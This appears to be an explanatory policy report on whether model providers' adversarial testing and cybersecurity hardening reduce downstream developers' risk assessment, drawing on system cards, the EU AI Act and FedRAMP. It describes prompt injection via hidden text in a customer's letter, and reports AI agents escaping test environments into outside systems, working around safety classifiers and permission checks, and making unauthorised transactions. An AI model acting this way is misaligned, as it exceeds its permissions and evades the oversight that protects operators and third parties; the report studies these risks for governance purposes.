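# Does adversarial testing and security hardening of foundation models simplify risk assessment for the developers who build on them?

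## What do model providers test and secure, and what must application developers assess?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. European Union law uses the term general-purpose AI model. The companies that train these models and supply them to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called providers or upstream developers. Downstream developers, who are far more numerous, build on models that someone else trained. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. They cite Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, which grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. They use "downstream developer" only for those who fine-tune or otherwise modify a model,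 but in the wider sense the term also includes firms that use a model unmodified.

Providers protect their models through adversarial testing and cybersecurity hardening. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or automated search deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. Cybersecurity hardening protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its training pipeline and its hosting from theft, tampering and intrusion. A common argument is that when a few providers do this work well, the many developers who build on their models have less to assess themselves. A developer inherits a provider's safeguard or test result by relying on it instead of building or repeating it. How much a developer can inherit depends on whether the developer and the provider are assessing the same thing.

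### A model and an application are different objects

Providers mostly test a model, but users interact with an application, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it reads, the tools it can call, and the filters and permissions around it. Under the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, something is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and the size of a risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) pairs that definition with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that safety emerges from a whole system, not from any single component.

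Providers' own figures show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the product around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, reports many results both for the bare model and for the same weights inside Anthropic's consumer chat product. Developers get the bare model through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. The consumer product adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the bare model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases and the consumer version in 94%. On child safety the figure rose from 84% to 100%, while on election integrity it went from 90% to 88%, which is no real change. Written instructions can therefore greatly improve a model's results in one area and do nothing in another,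 and developers cannot tell which from the bare model's score. Anthropic encourages API developers to add their own system prompt safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar comparison. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, gave them ambiguous tasks designed to provoke mistakes, and measured how often they made unauthorised transactions. With instructions on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer Astra, with no change to either model's weights. Because OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, these figures do not estimate rates in everyday use.

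A model's answer is also separate from what the software then does with it. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) examines applications that use a model for decisions that ordinary program logic cannot easily express. A model might return "valid claim, 97% probability", which describes the text it received but does not establish that the next operation, such as a bank transfer, complies with the company's security policy. The paper adds that developers may decline stricter safeguards because they want fewer false rejections or uninterrupted automation, so an application's risk depends partly on commercial choices that the model provider does not make.

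### What providers test

Providers publish their results in long documents, usually called system cards. Anthropic's runs past 200 pages.

Model providers put much of their effort into testing whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic judged that its September model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. These judgments determine which safeguards a model ships with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds and add protections when a model reaches one, or when they cannot rule out that it has. Outside firms then try to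 break the protections. One of them, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 on cyber tasks and could not obtain output fit for use as a weapon.

For the broader category of harmful requests, Anthropic runs single-prompt tests covering 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages: English, French, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. In longer test conversations, a second model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. Anthropic also counts refusals of innocent requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly.

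In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the application will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if its user or developer had given them. This can happen even when the user means no harm. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. It varies widely with the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the defences in place, so it means little unless those are also known. On a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, an attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 tries at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of them, and in 18 with Anthropic's injection detectors turned on.

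Providers also look for misbehaviour that no attacker prompts, such as a model overstepping its permissions, misreporting its work or slipping past monitoring. OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Providers test for factual errors separately. OpenAI, for example, reruns ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The range of tests looks fairly settled, at least at Anthropic, because the card for the next Claude release covers the same areas (reviewed chapter by chapter in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

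Providers run many of their tests on the model without its production safeguards, to check that the underlying behaviour is sound. The published scores may therefore not describe the service a developer buys or the application it builds. Providers also decide what result counts as acceptable, and a hospital or a bank may need a different threshold. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that the companies' frameworks measure what a model can do and how tightly it is contained, against the companies' own standards of what is sufficient, and that this is closer to security than to safety. The paper concedes that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk.

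### What providers secure

Hardening protects the model itself, since anyone who steals the weights can run it without the provider's monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic are defending against both outside intruders and their own models. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), restricts who can reach them and isolates the systems on which it develops the model. It tightened these controls after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security alongside sandboxing, which confines training and evaluation runs so that they cannot reach other systems.

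Some developers buy model access directly from the provider, while others buy it through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, whose servers then handle their users' data. Providers can also limit who gets which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available by application to organisations doing beneficial work in those fields.

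### What is left for the developer

In a risk assessment, the assessor identifies possible harms, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, chooses safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes that developers do this for the system as a whole, setting criteria for tolerable risk and then designing the system so that the identified hazards occur less often.

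Provider tests feed mainly into the estimate of likelihood, and even there they supply one factor among several. For a hazard that starts with an attack, the arithmetic is roughly:

probability of harm = (chance that an attack arrives) × (chance that the model gives way to it) × (chance that nothing else stops the result)

An attack success rate measures how likely an attempted attack is to succeed. How often attackers try depends on what the application offers them, and whether a successful attack leads to harm depends on the permissions and checks the developer has built. Severity depends on the use. The same wrong sentence can be harmless in a language-learning app and expensive in a legal assistant.

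The developer's share of the work also varies with the way it builds.

| Way of building | What the developer adds or changes | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model as supplied, through an API | The choice of use and users | Weights, provider-side filters and, on its own servers, hosting |
| With instructions and documents | A system prompt and reference material, often through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's input | The same, but not the content of the documents |
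| With tools | Functions the model can call, such as search, email or payment; an application whose model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent | The same, but not what the tools can do |
| Fine-tuned | The weights themselves, through further training for a narrower purpose | Hosting and training limits, if the work runs through the provider's API |
| Run from open weights | Potentially everything, since anyone can download, run and modify the model | Almost nothing after release |

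Providers are unlikely to foresee every modification developers make to a model. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer who holds the weights may be better equipped to find and fix the risks of its own modifications than one who fine-tunes through an API and cannot inspect the result.

### An example: an insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a model that the provider hosts, without changing the model's weights. The insurer writes a system prompt, connects its policy documents, and gives the model a tool that can approve payments of up to 500 euros without a human signature. Customers write in German or English and upload documents such as repair bills and doctors' notes, which the assistant reads before it answers. Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover seven languages, but German is not one of them.

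The insurer's first list of hazards might contain these five:

1. A user persuades the assistant to give dangerous instructions, for making a poison, say, that have nothing to do with insurance.
2. An intruder breaks into the servers that host the model.
3. A customer uploads a letter with hidden text that tells the assistant to approve a payment, and the assistant approves it.
4. The assistant tells a customer that the policy covers water damage when it does not.
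5. The assistant discloses details from one customer's file to another customer.

The 500-euro limit caps a single payment. It does not cap how many people send the same letter.

### Three readings of the claim

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework for providers from a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, states that risk evaluations of specific use cases by application developers "are still important". It thus rejects one reading of the claim that upstream testing simplifies downstream assessment, namely that provider testing replaces the insurer's assessment altogether. On that reading, the insurer would file the system card and look into none of the five hazards. This would be justified only if no application built on the model had a hazard outside the provider's tests and protections, so a single counterexample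 would refute it. Hardly anyone defends full replacement explicitly, but a purchasing checklist whose only question is whether the vendor red-teams its model comes close in practice.

A more modest version is partial replacement, in which the insurer drops some hazards from its list and keeps the rest. For each hazard it drops, someone must show that the provider's protection remains intact in the application and covers the harm as it would occur there. A high average score across many tests cannot show this, and it does not settle what the law allows the insurer to leave to the provider.

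On the weakest reading, provider testing only gives the insurer evidence. The insurer must still assess every risk on its list, but it starts with better estimates and can spend its testing hours on what the provider did not test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) comes close to this view in its advice on technically advanced systems. It says that model developers can help those who build such systems by issuing detailed model cards and explaining the purpose and limits of their model-level evaluations. This reading requires proof that application developers can get, understand and apply the results with less effort than running their own tests would take. That might not be true even if every provider test were flawless, for instance if the results were irrelevant to what the insurer needs to know.

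## Why were testing duties placed on model providers, and what do they leave to others?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack and secure them. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, contained no such duty. It regulated AI by use, and anyone who put a system on the market for a high-risk use had to show that it met the law's requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the current law, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so it did not fit this scheme. In 2022 and 2023, trade bodies and non-profit groups campaigned to move some of the work to model providers, and the belief that provider testing saves developers effort comes largely from that campaign.

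### The case for testing at the source

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, objected to the first draft in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. It argued that a company adapting a large model would have to document training data it had never seen, guarantee robustness it could not build in, and take the supplier's risk management on trust. The Alliance wanted providers to make their models conform to European requirements as far as possible before selling them, which would lower compliance costs for everyone downstream.

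The Mozilla Foundation agreed that small firms could not meet all the duties themselves, but thought that providers could not either. Its late-2022 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, hosted by Open Future, gives an invented example in which company A uses company B's model to summarise job applicants' writing samples, and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. A cannot see B's training data or the model's design. B does not know how A uses the model, so it cannot test accuracy for that purpose or plan how humans should oversee it. Mozilla concluded that each company should take on the duties it can meet, with A testing the finished system under realistic conditions.

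In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed leaving foundation models out of the EU AI Act's binding rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, replied with *Protect the EU AI Act*. It called foundation models a "single failure point" whose flaws application developers could neither trace nor repair, and demanded mandatory internal and external red teaming of the model. The Future Society, a think tank, proposed the heaviest duties for the smallest group of companies, the providers of cutting-edge models. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) counted about 10 of these providers, about 14 providers of less general models (six companies appeared in both groups) and more than 400 companies selling generative AI systems. That makes roughly 18 model providers, with more than 20 application companies for each.

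The campaign's argument has four premises: only providers have the access that testing requires, only they have the resources for it, one test serves many applications, and one flaw affects all of those applications.

Providers have access that nobody else has to the weights, the training data and the model without its production filters. But a developer can attack a hosted model through the same interface it builds on, and that is enough for the insurer to find out whether its claims assistant obeys hidden text in a customer's letter. With an open-weight model, most of the provider's advantage disappears. Mozilla's company B also lacks access, because it can't see how the model is used. Unequal access is therefore a reason to divide the testing between the two companies, as Mozilla asked, and not a reason to think the provider could do all of it.

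The claim about resources is strongest for training. The Alliance was right that only a handful of companies can afford to build a cutting-edge model, but it does not follow that only they can afford to test one, because costs differ enormously from test to test. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes rare specialists and tight security, whereas an insurer already employs people who know its policies and can check whether an assistant misstates the cover for water damage. Downstream developers also range from individuals and start-ups to multinational corporations, according to Williams and colleagues.

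The number of applications one test can serve depends on the harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous in an insurance chatbot as in a cookery app, so a provider that makes its model refuse to give them reduces the risk in both. The cookery app cannot make payments, so a test for unauthorised payments is irrelevant to it. The gap between Anthropic's scores for its bare model and for its consumer product suggests that even harms common to all applications may occur at different rates in each.

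A flaw in a foundation model reaches every application built on it. That is the best reason to test models well, but developers still have good reason to run their own tests. If they all rely on the provider, nobody is left to find the flaws it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 developers each have a 3% chance of noticing such a flaw in their own tests. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The others benefit only if that developer reports the flaw and the provider repairs it. Many weak and varied tests can catch something that one strong test overlooked, and those tests would be lost under a rule that let every developer rely on the provider's result instead of testing.

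### The case for regulating uses instead

Opponents of duties on models compared models to hammers, arguing that nothing in a hammer's design can stop its owner from hitting someone. They also said that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. The Future of Life Institute answered that companies already sell access to models as a product, and that few other products can supply instructions for malware or a pathogen.

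A better argument for regulating uses than the hammer comparison is that much of an application's risk comes from its use. The company that builds an assistant, rather than the one that trained the model, decides whether the assistant may pay out money without a signature. A rule about payments applies to the company that can change the outcome. It also stays relevant when the model is replaced, and an authority that understands insurance oversees it.

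Regulating uses works less well when the user is the wrongdoer. Someone who wants malware will not carry out a conformity assessment first, so the law has to act on whoever supplies the capability. Much of the dispute arose because the two sides had different harms in mind. The campaigners for upstream testing did not deny that use matters. The Future of Life Institute wrote that application developers would still have to reduce the risks of their particular use, and the Alliance spoke of lowering costs, not eliminating them. The campaigners did not claim that upstream testing could replace downstream assessment altogether.

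### When does sharing a test save money?

The Alliance's point about costs can be put as a formula. Suppose N companies each build an application on the same model, and each would otherwise run the same adversarial test at a cost of F. Together they spend NF. If the provider runs the test once and each company spends c on checking that the result applies to its own application, the total is F + Nc. The saving is the difference:

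NF − (F + Nc) = (N − 1)F − Nc

Sharing saves money as long as c is smaller than F(N − 1)/N, which is almost exactly F when N is large. With thousands of applications, whether sharing saves money depends almost entirely on the cost of the check. The table uses invented figures, with 1,000 applications and a test that costs €200,000.

| Cost of one check (c) | Every company runs the test | Provider tests once, every company checks | Saving |
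|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €200 million | €5.2 million | €194.8 million |
| €150,000 | €200 million | €150.2 million | €49.8 million |
| €210,000 | €200 million | €210.2 million | −€10.2 million |

Checking a provider's test result can take more work than producing one. A company may spend weeks obtaining the provider's report and reconstructing the test conditions, find that the test covered neither the language nor the tools the company uses, and then run its own test anyway.

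The formula assumes that every company would otherwise have run the test. If only 20 of the 1,000 would have done so, they would have spent €4 million in total, while one shared test and 1,000 cheap checks cost €5.2 million. Society then pays €1.2 million more than before. The extra spending may be worthwhile, since 980 applications that would have gone untested are now built on a tested model, but the benefit is greater safety rather than less paperwork.

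The €5,000 check can also lead a company to trust a result that does not hold for its application, when its own test would have exposed the problem. If this happens to one company in ten and each mistake costs €2 million, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.1 × €2 million, or €200 million, which is more than the whole saving in the first row.

The benefit to a single developer depends on the share of its total assessment work that goes away. Suppose the insurer needs €200,000 for the common test and another €300,000 for hazards that only it can assess, such as forged letters and wrong answers about cover. If a €5,000 check of the provider's testing replaces the common test, the insurer's bill falls from €500,000 to €305,000, a cut of 39%. If the check costs €150,000, the bill falls to €450,000, a cut of 10%. The cost of the check, c, depends largely on what the provider discloses, so the legal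 rules on disclosure matter as much to the claim as the rules on testing.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The final law puts duties at both levels. It uses "provider" for companies that market a general-purpose model and for companies that market an AI system or put one into service under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, includes these definitions. In the Act's terms, the insurer is the provider of its claims assistant. Here, "provider" on its own still means the company that trains the model.

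Article 55 contains the testing duty. It applies only to models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on them. That is the campaigners' single failure point in legal form. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations by which developers measure computing effort. The provider of such a model must:

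- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The adversarial testing required by Article 55 is meant to find and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Of the insurer's five hazards, the cybersecurity duty applies directly to an intruder in the provider's servers. Dangerous instructions fall under the testing duty if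 they could cause large-scale harm, which a recipe for an ordinary poison could not. The law does not require the provider to test for the forged letter, the wrong answer about water damage or the leaked customer file, though providers do test for more than the law requires. Article 55 does not require a provider to test a model against attack if the model falls below the systemic-risk level.

Article 53(1)(b) applies to a wider group of providers. They must give developers who integrate the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Models under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Annex XII requires the information to cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and number of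 parameters, input and output formats, licence, the technical means needed for integration, and information about the training data.

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires providers to document evaluation results and describe any red teaming for the authorities. Annex XII, which covers the information given to developers, does not list adversarial test results. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) likens this information duty to a model card, a standard data sheet with benchmark results, known risks and failure modes, and concludes that it gives integrators what they need for their own risk management. But Annex XII requires less than that. A developer can still argue that its general clause about limitations covers a model's known weaknesses against attack, but the provider could supply every item on the list without disclosing any attack success rates.

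### Can developers read the safety reports?

Developers who build on a model have no right to see its provider's test results. Many providers meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code's safety and security commitments. A signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report with its risk assessment, test results and safeguards. Both documents go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential.

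Developers can get information about a model in two ways under the Code. Signatories publish a summary of the report if that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, though they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also commit to giving downstream developers further information on request, normally within 14 days, if the developer needs it to understand the model's limitations or comply with the Act. The insurer could ask how the model performed against hidden instructions in German documents, but the provider may never have run such a test.

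Providers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a full report on how a model's safeguards fail would help attackers. But a developer who can see only the headline result has to repeat part of the test or take the result on trust.

A developer who believes that a provider has broken the rules can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure, which covers the information duties and, for the most advanced models, evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity. Complaints cannot be anonymous and must contain reasons and enough detail for the Commission to assess them. A developer can feasibly provide this when the provider has sent no documentation, but it is much harder for a developer who suspects poor red teaming, because the proof would be in a report the developer cannot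 read.

### What stays with the developer

If the application is high-risk, Article 9 requires its developer to carry out a full risk assessment. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for the system's intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. The developer must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand and suited to its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, so the developer cannot meet this duty with only a general attack success rate from the model provider.

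Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour or outputs. The attacks listed in the article include poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause the model to make mistakes. Some of these attacks act on the model and others on the finished system, but the system's developer is responsible for protecting against all of them.

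Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, and the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July. One new provision shows how legislators can write legal inheritance into the Act. If a high-risk system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in that law, the AI Act deems it to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the developer need not prove the same thing twice. The Act contains no such presumption for systems built on a model that its provider has tested under Article 55.

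The amendment did strengthen developers' claims to information. Under Article 25(4), the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply fully. The list of suppliers now expressly includes those who supply an AI model, and the exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A breach can now lead to a fine. This gives developers who need test results a much stronger basis for requesting them than Annex XII does, but only for high-risk systems.

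Article 25(2) covers companies that turn someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants. Such a company legally becomes the system's provider. The original supplier must then help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Mozilla had warned against such an exemption in 2022, arguing that suppliers would use a line in their instructions to avoid responsibility.

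None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' reasons for the delay: technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were late, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The dates are now as follows.

| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII: information for developers | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
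| Article 55: adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same dates |
| Articles 9, 15 and 25, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Developers of high-risk systems and, under Article 25, their suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 15 and 25, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules may never apply to the insurer. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, and an assistant that handles water damage claims does neither. Since August 2026, the insurer has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but the Act does not oblige it to run an Article 9 risk assessment or entitle it to an Article 25 agreement. The insurer still bears the cost of a wrong payment or a leaked file under contract law, data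 protection law and insurance rules, so it has good reason to assess risks that the Act does not address. However, it has weaker rights to the information it needs than a high-risk developer would have.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has a similar rule for banks that buy models from vendors. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Such a bank should satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to the bank's case, validate its own use of the model, and monitor the results. The vendor's tests thus count as evidence, but the bank's board remains responsible. This is close to the weakest reading of the claim about foundation models, on which provider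 tests inform the developer's assessment but replace none of it. However, the British rule puts the whole burden on the buyer. If a vendor will not disclose enough, the bank has to find another way to gain assurance or do without the model. In the EU, the developer of a high-risk system will be able to invoke a duty on the supplier.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

A developer that fine-tunes a model has changed the thing its provider tested. Treating every such developer as a model provider would be heavy-handed, so under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original. If a modifier cannot find out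 that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier may instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Few companies will come near the compute threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and they report that the AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be in scope. If cost is a fair guide to computation, the threshold is more than 30 times the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning. A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms, but weakening a model's safeguards can take very little compute. A developer might therefore undo much of what the provider tested under Article 55 without taking on any of the provider's duties under it.

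Williams and colleagues set out three ways of dealing with this gap.

Governments could directly regulate the companies that modify models. A regulator could then act against the company that made a model dangerous, and honest developers would know what the law expects of them. But there are thousands of these companies, compliance is hardest for the small ones, and a company with only API access to a model may not be able to tell that it has damaged a safeguard.

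Alternatively, governments could require providers to guard against harmful modifications, for example by restricting fine-tuning, checking who their customers are, or testing with a safety margin that allows for later improvements. This would keep the number of regulated companies small and build on what several providers already do. But it would also give providers a reason to forbid useful changes and watch their customers closely, and many of the measures are impractical once a model's weights are public.

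Governments could instead pass no new rules and rely on guidance and tort law, which compensates people for harm. Tort law can deal with dangers nobody foresaw, but it applies only after the damage is done, and an injured person may find it very hard to prove what happened inside a model.

The paper recommends issuing guidance now, requiring providers to account for likely modifications, and closely monitoring whether direct regulation of developers who modify models becomes necessary. If it does, the paper proposes starting with models that are already regulated. The test would be whether the developer knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards, or had other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. This test fits the problem better than a threshold based on a fraction of training compute, though it is harder to prove and depends partly on a developer's honesty about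 what it knew.

The paper suggests that providers may come to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough within stated limits. A developer that modifies the model could then meet its duty by showing that its version stays within those limits, without building its own safety case. The provider's work would replace part of the developer's assessment, but the burden of proof would be on the developer. This would work only if the provider has stated the limits and let the developer read them.

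### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Just before that date, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

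The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers, and Soares describes their main subjects as protection against security threats, independent external testing, and monitoring after release. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the AI companies should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

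A run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems prompted the warning. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the consequences for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information. These requests cover the same subjects as the August round, so they may be the same letters. Soares also reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not filed a report required by the Act on a May incident, in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the regulator does not learn of such an incident, developers who build on the model have little chance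 of accounting for it in their own assessments.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Office's powers reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some of the models in these incidents were unreleased. The Commission holds that the duties of systemic-risk providers run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when something enters the market. The legal position is clearer for developers who build on released models, but the evidence about a model often comes from tests done before its release.

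The AI Office supervises model providers, AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other applications. The regulator that can read a provider's safety report therefore usually doesn't supervise companies like the insurer. Many national authorities were also slow to start. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their central contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

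## Which of the provider's cybersecurity protections reach the application?

Companies that rent computing power from a cloud supplier already rely on the supplier's security work. A firm that keeps its records in Amazon's data centres, for example, relies on Amazon to maintain the door locks and on an auditor to check them. Most AI providers also deliver their models as a cloud service, so if the insurer with the claims assistant can inherit any of the provider's protections, it should be able to inherit the security of the servers.

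### Inheritance in cloud computing

In security standards, a control is any safeguard, from a door lock to a backup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the terms that federal agencies use. Under its glossary entry *control inheritance*, a system inherits a control when people other than those responsible for the system develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor that control. If nobody has assessed a safeguard, or nobody checks that it still works, the customer has not inherited a control in NIST's sense, even if the supplier promises that it works. Inheritance can also be partial. NIST's *hybrid control* describes a safeguard that combines a part common to several systems with a part specific to one.

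FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, uses these definitions in its documents so that agencies can share one assessment of a service instead of each doing their own. Its template for security plans (FedRAMP, 2023) has cloud suppliers record where every control comes from, using categories that include these four.

| Origin of the control | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
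| Inherited | Another authorised supplier provides it | A software company relies on the physical security of the data centre it rents |
| Shared | Supplier and customer each do part | Both train their own staff in security |
| Configured by customer | The supplier builds the feature and the customer must set it correctly | User profiles, permitted network addresses |
| Provided by customer | The customer brings its own hardware or software | A sign-on system for two-factor login |

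A supplier may claim to inherit a security control only from a service that FedRAMP has authorised. If it uses any other service, it is fully responsible for the control, even when the other company does the work. An independent assessor must confirm that customers can inherit a feature. If they can inherit it only when they use the service in a particular way, the supplier must describe that use and the assessor must check it. Customers test the controls they are responsible for, and the supplier has no duty to test those controls.

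Customers also need to know which security work is left to them. In slides on reusing authorisations, NIST advises suppliers to list what a customer may inherit and what it must still do, including configuring any inherited features that require it. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires suppliers to explain how customers can get and use the supplier's guide to secure settings. In the cost formula for shared tests, documents like these keep *c*, the cost of one customer's check, low. The template belongs to an older version of the scheme, which FedScoop reports will stay available until June 2027. The new rules become mandatory in January 2027, and FedRAMP says their purpose is still consistent reuse across government.

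AI services have started to go through this process. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. Agencies can start from the existing assessment's scope, evidence and division of responsibilities, though each still makes its own decision. Google's equivalent product has held a certification at the Low level since January, according to FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*.

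OpenAI says the evidence shows how it configures and operates its cloud service. That makes it good evidence about the risk of an intruder in the provider's servers, the second hazard on the insurer's list. It is poor evidence about whether the model will follow instructions hidden in a customer's letter, because securing the server does not change how the model responds to text.

### Who answers for what in an AI system

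The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to extend the cloud model of shared responsibility to AI. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Sector rules, company policy, staff training | The organisation using the system | Risk register, audit reports |
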